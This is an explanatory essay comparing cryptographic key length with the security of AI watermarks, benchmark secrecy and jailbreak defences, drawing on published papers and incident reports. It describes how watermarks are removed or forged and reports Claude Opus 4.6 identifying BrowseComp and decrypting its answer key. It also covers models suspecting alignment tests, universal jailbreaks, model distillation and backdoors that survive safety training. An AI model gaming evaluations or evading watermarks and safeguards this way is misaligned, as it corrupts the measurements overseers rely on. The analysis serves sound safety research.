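Here T is the number of tokens in the text, G is the number of marked ones, and g is the share of the vocabulary that the software marks at each step. A text without a watermark would contain gT marked tokens on average, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that count. So z is how many standard deviations G is above that average. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest calling a text watermarked if z is above 4. Only about 3 in 100,000 texts without a watermark should score that high.

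Suppose g is 0.5 and a text of 200 tokens contains 130 marked ones. A text without a watermark would contain 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 7.1, so z is about 4.2 and the detector reports a watermark. In a text of 50 tokens with the same proportion of marked ones, z is about 2.1. Roughly one in 60 texts without a watermark would score that high by chance, so the detector can't safely report a watermark.

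With a small open model, Kirchenbauer and colleagues got an average of 159.5 marked tokens in every 200, and the detector recognised 98.4% of the texts. The texts it missed were mostly predictable, typically passages the model had memorised from human writing. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the test flagged unmarked texts more often than the theory allows, so the false-alarm rate given by the formula may be too low.

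### The marks now in use

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind watermark that uses a knockout tournament to choose tokens instead of raising their scores. In a simple version, the software draws eight candidate tokens using the model's ordinary probabilities. Functions that depend on the key and the last few tokens give each candidate a 0 or a 1. The candidates meet in pairs, the higher score wins, and the winner of the last round becomes the next token. The detector checks whether a text's tokens score higher than expected by chance.

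Every token keeps the probability the model gave it when averaged over the random splits, so the watermark doesn't push the model towards odd words. Google tested the watermark on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses and found no loss of quality. Claude's watermark is a version of the same method, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026).

For images, Google trained one neural network to add a faint pattern to a finished picture and another to find it. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, report that the system had marked over ten billion images and video frames. A version for outside partners hides 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel picture, enough to record which customer's model made it. Google has also marked the output of its music generator Lyria, according to Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*.

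Developers also attach signed notes to image files, following an industry standard called C2PA. Cryptography protects these notes against forgery, but a screenshot of the image doesn't include them.

### The key and the signal

A text watermark has two safety margins, and the DES record helps us judge only one of them. The record indicates that the secret key is safe, because the developer can make it as long as it likes with almost no extra computing.

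The other margin is the strength of the signal. Lengthening the key from 128 bits to 256 doesn't strengthen the signal, because G, g and T in the formula for z stay the same. Removing the signal also isn't a search through a fixed number of possibilities, so it doesn't meet the first of the five conditions behind the DES forecast.

The signal depends on how much text there is and how freely the model could choose its words. If p is the share of tokens that are marked, the text needs

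T = z² g (1 − g) / (p − g)²

tokens to reach a given z. With g at 0.5 and a threshold of 4, that is 178 tokens if 65% of them are marked, 400 if 60% are, and 1,600 if 55% are. An edit that removes half of the excess over chance therefore quadruples the length that the detector needs.

Longer text is the closest equivalent a text watermark has to extra key bits, but the developer doesn't control the length, since a user may ask for a 50-word email. The developer could instead favour the marked tokens more strongly, but that would make the writing worse.

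### What it takes to remove or forge a mark

*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026), from Meta and the University of Maryland, is the most recent broad test. It measured how often different changes removed the watermark from texts of about 360 tokens written by a 7-billion-parameter model. A smaller open model did the rephrasing, without access to the key or the detector. One of the two designs in the table goes back to a 2022 proposal by Scott Aaronson, which SynthID-Text also builds on.

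| Watermark design | Keys | Mark gone after rephrasing | Mark gone after changing 10% of words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aaronson | 1 | 70% | 1.5% |
| Aaronson | 2 | 82% | 7% |
| Kirchenbauer and colleagues | 1 | 90% | 9% |
| Kirchenbauer and colleagues | 2 | 95% | 34% |

The second key weakened both designs, presumably because the two keys have to share the same words. In a cipher, by contrast, more secret material normally makes an attack harder.

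Milis and colleagues also measured how much a public detector would help an attacker. If it answered only yes or no, rephrasing succeeded in removing the watermark 81% to 99% of the time. Forgery, which means putting the watermark on text that the model didn't write, almost never worked when the attacker had no detector or only a yes-or-no one. With a detector that revealed a score for every token, it worked on up to 79% of rephrased texts. As a compromise, they propose publishing a detector for one of two keys and keeping the other private. Tampering that relies on the public detector then unbalances the two scores, which lets the developer catch most forgeries.

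An attacker can also learn the pattern of marked words from a large sample of a model's output, without finding the key. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026) did this with 10,000 texts, fewer than earlier studies had needed. Afterwards, the detectors did about as well as random guessing. This is a shortcut in the cryptographer's sense, and a longer key wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

Published prices for such attacks go back to 2024. In February 2024, Jovanović and colleagues reported that an attacker could learn a watermark's pattern for under $50 in fees for querying the marked model, and could then remove and forge marks with an average success rate above 80%. They knew of no text watermark in use at the time. In October, *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models* (2024) put the computing cost of another attack at under $10.

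The $50 and $10 figures don't form a price series. The $50 was spent on queries and the $10 on rented chips, in different attacks on different watermark designs, and both figures are upper limits. If they were comparable, the fivefold drop in eight months would mean a halving time of less than four months. Both costs are also one-off, like the cost of making precomputed tables for DES.

Ordinary rephrasing doesn't need that preparation. At RAND's 2024 figure of half a cent per thousand tokens, rephrasing one of the 360-token texts costs about a fifth of a cent, so another halving of the price would save about a tenth of a cent. Unlike DES, whose safety margin took decades to disappear, text watermarks had almost no margin against a determined person by the time developers began to use them widely.

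### The argument that no watermark can be strong

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't remove it without making the output clearly worse. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

- The attacker can judge whether a changed answer is as good as the original.
- The attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and a reasonable number of them can lead from one good answer to practically any other.

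The proof depends on the detector having to avoid false alarms. If the detector rarely flags unmarked text, most of the possible good answers must count as unmarked, so someone who can move freely among the good answers will probably end up at an unmarked one. The new answer can differ in meaning from the old one. For example, a student who wants to hide the use of AI can submit a different essay that would get the same grade.

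This attacker never uses the key, so the result holds for a key of any length. Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack on three text watermarks. On the one designed by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the attack lowered the average z-score from 6.2 to 1.6, and GPT-4 rated the text's quality only slightly lower.

The assumptions may be too generous to the attacker. In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) made up to 1,000 successive changes to each text, then asked other models which of two originals it had come from. The models could always identify the original, so the changes hadn't led freely from one good answer to another. The best automatic judge of quality was only 77% accurate when checked against human judgments. These attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time, but only about 10% of the time once human reviewers had excluded texts whose quality had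 dropped.

I don't think these results rescue strong watermarks, because the proof's assumptions are sufficient for an attack but not necessary.

A text can keep a recognisable subject and structure but lose the pattern in its word choices. The rephrasing that Milis and colleagues tested succeeded far more often, but they measured quality with an automatic similarity score, so human reviewers might have rejected some of their successes too.

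### What better designs can and can't fix

In a 2023 watermarking scheme by Miranda Christ and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues discuss, no feasible computation can tell marked output from unmarked output without the key. A longer key does add security here, because an attacker who can't detect a pattern can't learn it from samples. But rephrasing remains a threat because it doesn't require the attacker to detect the mark.

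Error-correcting watermarks repeat the hidden information so that a detector can repair damage. Suppose an edit has a 10% chance of flipping each stored copy of a bit. If the watermark stores every bit five times and the detector takes a majority vote, it misreads fewer than 1% of the bits. If a complete rewrite makes every copy random, the vote is wrong half the time, however many copies there are. Repetition also needs space that a short text doesn't have.

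Digital signatures would let anyone check a mark without letting them forge one. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) proves that such a mark is possible if its components are robust enough, but building those components remains a problem. According to Milis and colleagues, nobody yet has a cryptographic design that is robust, fast and publicly checkable.

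The strongest argument for watermarks is that most people won't try to remove them. In the Meta and Maryland test, the mark remained detectable in 66% to 98% of the texts after a tenth of the words were changed, so someone who copies an answer and edits it lightly will often leave the mark in place. Zhang and colleagues concede that weak marks can keep AI text out of training data and make cheating less convenient.

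Gowal and colleagues similarly aim to make outsiders' attacks on image watermarks too expensive to carry out at scale, and don't expect perfect security. This kind of protection does depend on computing costs. Rephrasing a million short texts at a fifth of a cent each costs about $2,000. If the cost halves every 18 months, the same job will cost about $20 in ten years, which would no longer discourage a spammer.

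### Cheaper computing and better models

Cheaper computing also helps the defender a little. Adding a mark takes almost no extra computation, and a detector doesn't have to run the language model. Gowal and colleagues expect platforms to check most of the content people share online, but more checks mean more false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 3 in 100,000, a detector would wrongly flag about 30,000 of every billion human-written texts.

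More capable models mostly help the attacker. They can rephrase a text with less damage, and Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer next words, which leaves fewer choices that can carry a watermark. If that lowered the share of marked tokens from 65% to 60%, a detector would need more than twice as much text.

A user may not need to remove a watermark, because someone who runs an open-weight model controls the software that draws the tokens and can leave the watermark out. In AISI's comparison, open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability. If the gap in writing ability is similar, users need a developer's watermarked models only for writing that its newest models can do and open-weight models can't.

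### Text that is already public

Nobody can add a watermark to copies of a text that readers already have, or improve one that is already there. Gowal and colleagues can update their detector at any time, but published images keep their original mark, so the detector has to recognise every old version of the mark, whatever its weaknesses.

Diffie's warning about old tapes applies only in part to watermarks. A student who wants to hide an essay's origin usually has to remove the watermark before handing it in, because the teacher keeps a copy that cheaper computers and better rephrasing tools in 2035 won't change.

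A forger who learns the pattern of a 2026 watermark in 2030, though, can still produce new text that appears to come from a 2026 model. The developer can change the key for future output, but once the old pattern is known, the old mark is poor evidence that the model wrote a text unless something else shows when the text was written.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, audio and video. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Jarovsky (2026) wrote in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that systems already on the EU market had until 2 December to comply. Fines for large companies reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* that companies that use AI must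 also label content that looks authentic but isn't.

The EU AI Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking cost and the state of the art into account, so it doesn't demand a mark that nobody can remove. It also exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user supplied.

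About 190 organisations have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said marking harms quality only in very short texts and that the drafters had set the length threshold at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. With half the vocabulary marked and a detection threshold of 4, a 200-token text needs 129 marked tokens to be detected, so it can be edited only slightly before detection fails, unless it started with many more.

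Anthropic applies its marks worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit them to one region. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press releases written by people could carry an AI mark if Claude had cleaned up or translated them. Anthropic says that light proofreading leaves few words to mark, but that a translation does carry the watermark because Claude chooses every word. Its detector is still in private preview for regulators, journalists, researchers and some other organisations, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

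Outside the EU, Milis and colleagues cite a California law of 2024 and Indian rules of 2025 among the measures that require marking.

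## How do the secrets of AI evaluations get out?

The secrets of AI evaluations mostly get out because someone publishes them or shows them to the company whose model is being tested. Codebreaking plays little part. A test can start out secret, unlike a watermark, which has to work in text that anyone can copy. But testers have to show the model the questions every time, and they often want other researchers to repeat the test, so the test tends to become less secret over time.

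### What a test has to hide

An evaluation, or benchmark, may need to hide four things:

- **Its questions.** A model that has trained on them may remember a solution instead of working one out.
- **Its answers.** A model with web access can simply look them up.
- **Its scoring rules.** A model that knows exactly what the marker checks can pass without doing the task well.
- **The fact that it is a test.** This matters most in safety tests, because a model might behave better when it suspects that someone is checking.

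The simplest protection is a private question set. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, publishes some puzzles for practice and scores models on others. In November 2025, this helped Anthropic correct a chart of Claude Opus 4.5's scores. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model, the chart had shown scores on the public test puzzles, which the company had used in training. Anthropic replaced those scores with the foundation's results on a "semi-private" set that it hadn't used in training.

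Testers who want to publish a test can encrypt the answers, and sometimes the questions too. If they also publish the key, the encryption won't stop a determined reader, but it keeps readable answers out of search engines and the web pages that developers collect as training data.

They can also add a canary string, a long, unique run of characters that marks a document as test material. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove every document that contains it. *Reasons to care about canary strings* traces the idea to BIG-bench, a collection of language-model tasks from 2022, whose organisers wanted the string included in discussions of the test as well as in the tasks. The string can also reveal a leak afterwards, because a model that reproduces it has almost certainly trained on a document containing it, though that document may only have discussed the test.

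Canary strings depend on cooperation. They do not stop a developer who wants to train on the test to raise its model's scores, as *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out. They also fail if someone copies a question to another website without the string.

Replacing test questions regularly limits the damage from a leak. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that writes difficult search questions from live web pages. The set has 400 questions in English and 400 in Chinese, and the program can produce new ones whenever the old ones leak.

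Even a small leak can matter a great deal. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on web text that included varying numbers of copies of a mathematics test. A single copy reduced the models' prediction error below the level the researchers estimated that training on the clean text could reach with unlimited computing. Prediction error isn't the same as the share of questions answered correctly, and the largest model had only 344 million parameters.

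### The BrowseComp case

A model that can search the web may come across a test's answers while taking it, even if it never trained on them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for such leaks in six sets of medical questions. Their main search agent came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, one of the older sets, but to fewer than 1% of those in the newer MedXpertQA. The leaks raised scores by 4% at most, presumably because the agent would have answered many of those questions correctly anyway.

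BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI published in 2025 to measure how well models find obscure facts on the web. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 11 of them in unintended ways when several copies of the model worked together. In nine cases, the answer had already leaked onto the web in readable form. In the other two, Claude worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

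The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* retells Anthropic's account of those two cases. In one, Claude began with an ordinary search and processed about 30 million tokens from dozens of sites in twelve languages. After hundreds of failed searches, it examined the question itself, which was so oddly specific that it looked like a test item. Claude went through known benchmarks by name, ruled out GAIA after checking 122 of its questions, and eventually identified BrowseComp.

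The decryption method was in public code, so Claude wrote its own version. Its web tool couldn't read the encrypted file's format, but it found another copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and decrypted all 1,266 answers. It confirmed one of the two answers it needed with a normal web search and submitted the other without checking it.

Claude tried the same thing on 16 more questions and failed, for instance because a site required a login. In four cases it stopped looking for the answer and searched only for the benchmark, and it never gave a usable answer. Anthropic didn't count any of this as a safety failure, since nobody had told Claude to limit its searches.

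*Claude Opus 4.6 Breaks BrowseComp Benchmark by Deductive Reasoning* (2026) reports that one run used about 40.5 million tokens, 38 times the median. If this is the run that began with 30 million tokens of ordinary searching, Claude needed only about 10 million more to identify the test and get the answers. A later attempt could take far fewer, because a model that guessed the test's name at the start could skip nearly all of the work.

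Anthropic then corrected its published scores. The table combines the changes listed in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 and its *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model.

| Model and setup | Unintended solutions found by the improved check | Original score | Corrected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6, several agents | 11 | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 3 | 83.97% | 83.73% |
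| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 11 | 82.62% | 82.07% |
| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 9 | 74.72% | 74.01% |

The corrections are small because few questions leaked and Claude could solve some of those without the leak. Anthropic blocked the leaked pages and reran the 11 multi-agent problems. Opus 4.6 still got eight right, and Sonnet 4.6 got five. For the single-agent runs, Anthropic marked the suspect answers wrong, which may be slightly too harsh.

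The rates The Decoder gives for attempts to decrypt the answers, 0.87% with several agents and 0.24% with one, must also include ordinary leaks, because they match 11 and 3 problems out of 1,266. The big difference between the two setups may not be typical, since Sonnet 4.6 had almost as many unintended solutions with one agent as with several.

### Why the length of the key didn't matter

Headlines about cracked encryption annoyed at least one security blogger. flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Says AI Cracked Encryption! The Key Was in the Lock* argues that nothing was cracked, because the password was in the same public file as the encrypted answers. (The Decoder places it in the public code. Anyone could read it either way.)

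The software turns that password into a 256-bit key, which is far too long to find by brute force, but the length doesn't matter if the key is public. The cipher is also much simpler than DES. It combines the text with the key bit by bit and repeats the key when it runs out. The critic is right that this is a way of hiding answers from search engines, and that Claude's success is not evidence about the strength of real encryption.

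The file's canary string was an unfortunate choice of password, because a canary string has to be public for developers to filter out the file.

According to the blog, real access controls stopped nine of Claude's attempts, six through logins and three through restrictions on file types. The file-type restrictions were weak, though, because in the successful attempt Claude got around them by finding another copy.

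The only thing about BrowseComp still secret from Claude was which test the question came from. If there were 1,000 plausible benchmarks, identifying the right one would take about 10 bits of information, compared with 56 for a DES key. It may take less now, because later models can train on articles about this case.

### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. The benchmark has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the code as it was before the repair, and has to write a repair that passes tests kept secret from it. But because the projects are public, anyone can read the original repairs and the release notes that describe them.

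OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the company checked for leaks. It used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem in the benchmark. All three could reproduce some of the original repairs or problem descriptions word for word. Gemini did this for one problem when given only the problem's identification number.

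OpenAI also had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved reliably. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests accepted only one way of writing the repair, such as using a function name that the description never mentioned. Others checked for features that the description left out.

The leaks and the faulty tests made each other worse. A model that remembers the original repair can pass an unfair test that a capable programmer who has never seen the repair would often fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a setting that the description didn't clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it knew about the setting from the release notes of Django, the software project involved.

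Those 31 problems make up 6.2 percentage points of the test score. The best score on the test had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. The two figures don't measure the same thing, and GPT-5.2 may have solved some of the 31 without relying on memory. But memory could plausibly account for much of a rise that small.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the test "Flawed". OpenAI recommended replacing it with SWE-Bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder leaks, but later audited that test too and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. A new test can therefore be worse than it looks even if its questions are still secret. This is a particular problem for regular replacement, because writing hundreds of new questions leaves much less time for checking. Three experts had checked every problem in SWE-bench Verified and still missed the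 faults.

### How long a private test lasts

A private test set avoids the leaks that come with publication, but whoever runs the model receives the questions each time the set is used. A closed model runs on computers that its developer controls, so the tester has to send the questions there. The developer can promise not to keep them, but the tester usually has to rely on that promise. The tester can keep the answers private, but a developer that has the questions could pay experts to answer them. With an open-weight model, the tester can avoid sharing the questions by running the model on private machines.

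If each use has the same small chance q of leaking the questions, then

chance that the questions are still secret after n uses = (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 1%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance that the test is still secret falls to one half after 69 uses. That takes almost six years if someone runs the test once a month, but about ten weeks if someone runs it every day. The formula doesn't include the price of computing, so cheaper computing shortens the life of the test only if it leads people to run it more often.

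Private questions can also become too easy before they leak. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2025, and Opus 4.6 scored 69% in February 2026. At that pace, a test set kept secret for six years would stop distinguishing between the best models long before the six years were up.

### Recognising a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a pre-release test in which Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model infers this from clues such as an artificial situation or an oddly specific question. Two of the five conditions behind the DES forecast don't hold here, because the model doesn't search through a fixed number of possibilities and nothing confirms a correct guess.

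The 96% figure doesn't measure how well the model can tell tests from real work. If the model also suspected a test in 96% of real conversations, its suspicion wouldn't distinguish the two at all. Even then, the suspicion would be a problem for the tester, because it could affect how the model behaves in the test.

Longer keys don't stop a model from detecting that it is being tested. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, but they can't calculate in advance how much realism is enough, and a scenario that works on one model may not work on the next.

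### What can be repaired

Testers are in a better position than a developer whose weights have been stolen, because they can replace leaked questions, put the answers behind a login and rewrite unfair scoring rules before they test the next model.

Past scores are harder to correct. Anthropic could correct its BrowseComp results because it had a record of every search, but it found only the leaks its check could detect. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, Anthropic blocked known sources of answers, had another model review all the transcripts and had people confirm the suspicious ones. This still missed three cases, which a better check later found, and the score for Opus 4.6 fell from 53.1% to 53.0%.

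If a model saw the questions during training, there is no search record to review. Nobody can remove the questions from a finished model to find out exactly what it would have scored without them, and retraining it on cleaner data would produce a different model. OpenAI can stop using SWE-bench Verified, but it can't tell how much of the rise from 74.9% to 80.9% came from better programming and how much from memorization.

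## Why do learned systems have no equivalent of key length?

Learned systems have no equivalent of key length because nobody has found a setting that makes them vastly harder to attack with little extra work for the defender. Cryptographers call such a setting a security parameter. AES-256, for example, has twice as many key bits as AES-128 and runs 14 rounds instead of 10, so encryption takes about 40% more work, but searching for the key takes 2^128 times as much. Someone who doubts a forecast of how much work an attack will take can add key bits until an error in the forecast no longer matters.

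A learned protection is one that a model acquires in training. For example, developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and train smaller models, called classifiers, to screen requests and answers. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of forbidden requests. The UK AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested.

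### An unknown number of ways in

DES has 2^56 keys, and almost always only one of them decrypts a given message. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens, or about 2^1,661. If only one of those prompts worked and nothing distinguished it from the rest, the model would be far safer than AES-256. But an unknown number of prompts work, and attackers don't choose them at random. In one of the institute's tests, an expert needed only ten minutes because a suitable weakness was already public.

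The closest thing to a count covers only known attacks. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports how many known jailbreaks still worked on three successive Claude models: 130 on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The figures come from 0DIN, a company that pays people for jailbreaks, and its testing of Fable 5 stopped early, so 11 is a minimum. They are good evidence that Anthropic had blocked many known attacks, but they don't measure how many unknown ones remain. With DES, a searcher who has tried a quarter of the keys knows that three quarters are left.

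### When is a safeguard broken?

Anyone can check whether a DES key decrypts a message, but people can disagree about whether an attack on a model's safeguard succeeded, even when they can read the model's answers.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with strong safeguards against hacking. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic suspended access for all users until 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the researchers got past the safeguard but gained nothing by it, because much weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model the company tried could write the same demonstration.

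Another claim to have broken Fable 5 led to a similar dispute. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that Anthropic said some of the researcher's examples didn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information that was already public.

Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale, from 0 to 4, for jailbreaks that help with hacking. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to obtain. The company illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then would have scored high, but one that did so today would score 0, because every scanner now detects it.

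The price of breaking a safeguard depends on what counts as a break. The institute counts a jailbreak as strong if the model's answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. A stricter definition would give a higher price for the same model on the same day.

### A copy only has to behave alike

The answers a company sells from its model contain information about the model, so someone who wants the model may not need its weight file.

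In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) reported recovering one complete layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They estimated that recovering the same layer of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo would cost under $2,000 in queries. One layer isn't a working model, so these prices are a poor guide to the cost of a full copy.

Someone can build a useful imitation of a model cheaply without recovering any of its weights. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes imitations of two commercial embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. The imitations cost under $300 in total, but these models were much simpler products than a chatbot.

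*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. It didn't publish what the exchanges cost, but at an assumed one to ten cents each, the total would be between $160,000 and $1.6 million.

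These are one company's allegations, and distillation is an ordinary method. Anthropic says that laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller ones, and Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic objects that the accused laboratories broke its terms of service and regional restrictions.

The developer can't prevent such copying with a longer key. Decrypting a message with a DES key that has one wrong bit produces nonsense, but a model that behaves like Claude in nine cases out of ten may be worth nearly as much to the copier as an exact copy. If the developer blocks half the fraudulent accounts, the copier presumably still gets a model, though a somewhat worse one.

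### No floor under the price

Cryptographers can't prove that breaking AES takes a minimum amount of computation either, and someone could find a better attack tomorrow, as happened with HAWK. Learned systems differ from AES only in degree, but the difference is large. AES has a precise design, and in more than two decades of attacks, experts have found only shortcuts that barely weaken the full cipher. A developer may replace a chatbot's safeguards within weeks, so nobody can study them for decades. Nobody designed the trained model step by step either, so there is no equivalent of IBM's work to strengthen DES against one kind of shortcut.

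The effort measured in a test is therefore only an upper limit on the effort the easiest attack requires. If experts needed seven hours to defeat a safeguard, someone else may know a way that takes ten minutes. That person may not need expertise either. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### What the defender's spending buys

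Researchers have measured what the defender gets for more computing, and it is far less than a key bit provides.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison with cryptography. It borrows the idea of a work factor, the amount of computing an attacker needs to break a system, and applies it to ten open-weight models and three kinds of attack. It measures the average computing spent per request by the time an attack has succeeded on half of the requests.

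Three of the models belong to the Qwen2.5 family and differ mainly in size. The largest has about 15 times as many parameters (learned numbers) as the smallest. Between those two, the computation needed for the most demanding attack rose 20-fold, from 20 to 400 trillion operations. Most of that increase was automatic, because the attacker has to run the model many times and each run of a larger model takes more computation. The defender also has to do that extra computation for every answer to every user. The computation needed for the least demanding attack rose only 2.8-fold, from 8.2 to 22.8 trillion operations, which is equivalent to adding about one and a half bits to a key. A modern AI chip can do even the larger number of operations in under a second.

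Extra training doesn't reliably help either. Unlike an extra key bit, which never makes a cipher easier to search, it can make a model easier to attack. In another model family, Tulu 3, the effort needed for the easiest attack fell by half between an early stage of training and the final model, although the later stages made the model better at other things. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, dedicated safety training raised the effort needed for the easiest attack by about 16%, but it also made the model weaker against the most demanding attack, which had never reached a 50% success rate on the original model within the limits of the test.

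Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, let both sides spend more. They mostly studied models that sort texts into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email, because it is then clear whether an attack has worked. The defender repeatedly attacked its own model and trained it on the results, which is called adversarial training. They then measured how much computing an attacker needed to keep a 2% success rate. The relationship was roughly

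attacker's computing ∝ (defender's computing)^s, with s below 1

When the defender doubles its computing, the attacker's work rises by a constant factor, 2^s, which is less than two. If s were 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, the defender would need a million times as much computing to make the attack a thousand times harder. Adding ten bits to a key makes a key search about a thousand times longer and requires almost no extra computing from the defender.

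Adversarial training still helps the defender. On the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of the computing for the model's original training succeeded half the time. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the original computing, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. The defender also has to do this training only once, while in this experiment the attacker had to repeat the attack's computation for every text.

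Size alone was an unreliable defence. When the task was sorting film reviews, an attack that nearly always succeeded against the smallest model succeeded less than 20% of the time against the largest. On the spam task, a model over 50 times larger than another was easier to attack. But larger models learned more from each example in adversarial training, and Howe and colleagues think that sufficiently large ones could eventually take more resources to attack than to defend. This is a long extrapolation, because the largest model they trained this way had about 12 billion parameters.

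*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalysed the same kind of data and found a more encouraging pattern. The computing needed to bring an attack's success rate below 10% grew as the model's size to the power of 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times larger would therefore need about four times as much defensive computing, so defence would take up a shrinking share of the training budget as models grow. This doesn't contradict the result of Howe and colleagues, because Canale's finding concerns a fixed safety target and doesn't show what happens when the attacker uses more computing.

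Canale also ran an experiment on backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, in which knowledge mattered more than computing. A defender who knew the trigger removed the backdoor with 128 to 256 training examples, but when the defender didn't know it, the backdoor survived safety training in four of the five model sizes.

Developers can also spend more computing on each answer. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that this makes models much more robust if training has prepared them for it. The tests covered mostly small models that process images and text, and the paper cites other work in which extra computing increased the risk, for instance when users could see the model's reasoning.

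| Change | Extra cost to the defender | Effect on the attacker's cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AES-128 to AES-256 | About 40% more work per message | 2^128 times higher |
| Qwen2.5 about 15 times larger, most expensive attack | About 15 times more per answer | 20 times higher |
| Qwen2.5 about 15 times larger, cheapest attack | About 15 times more per answer | 2.8 times higher |
| Twice as much adversarial training | Twice as much computing, once | Less than 2 times higher |

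### A target that changes

The developer of a closed model can change it for every user at once. DES users had no such advantage, because nobody could strengthen the encryption of a message that an attacker had already copied. Less than three weeks after the export controls, Anthropic had trained a new classifier for Fable 5 that blocks the method in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases.

The classifier also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably innocent, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier's boundary still gains nothing dangerous. This "safety margin" is the closest thing a classifier has to extra key bits, because the developer can choose its width. But users notice every increase, while hardly anyone can tell whether a website uses AES-128 or AES-256. Anthropic had set its widest margin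 yet and still wrote that it is "probably impossible" to make a model fully robust.

Changes to a system also quickly make measurements of how long it takes to break out of date. The Decoder reported that in spring 2026 the institute needed six hours to defeat GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking and couldn't verify OpenAI's final fix. The six hours are therefore the time it took to break a version that OpenAI then changed.

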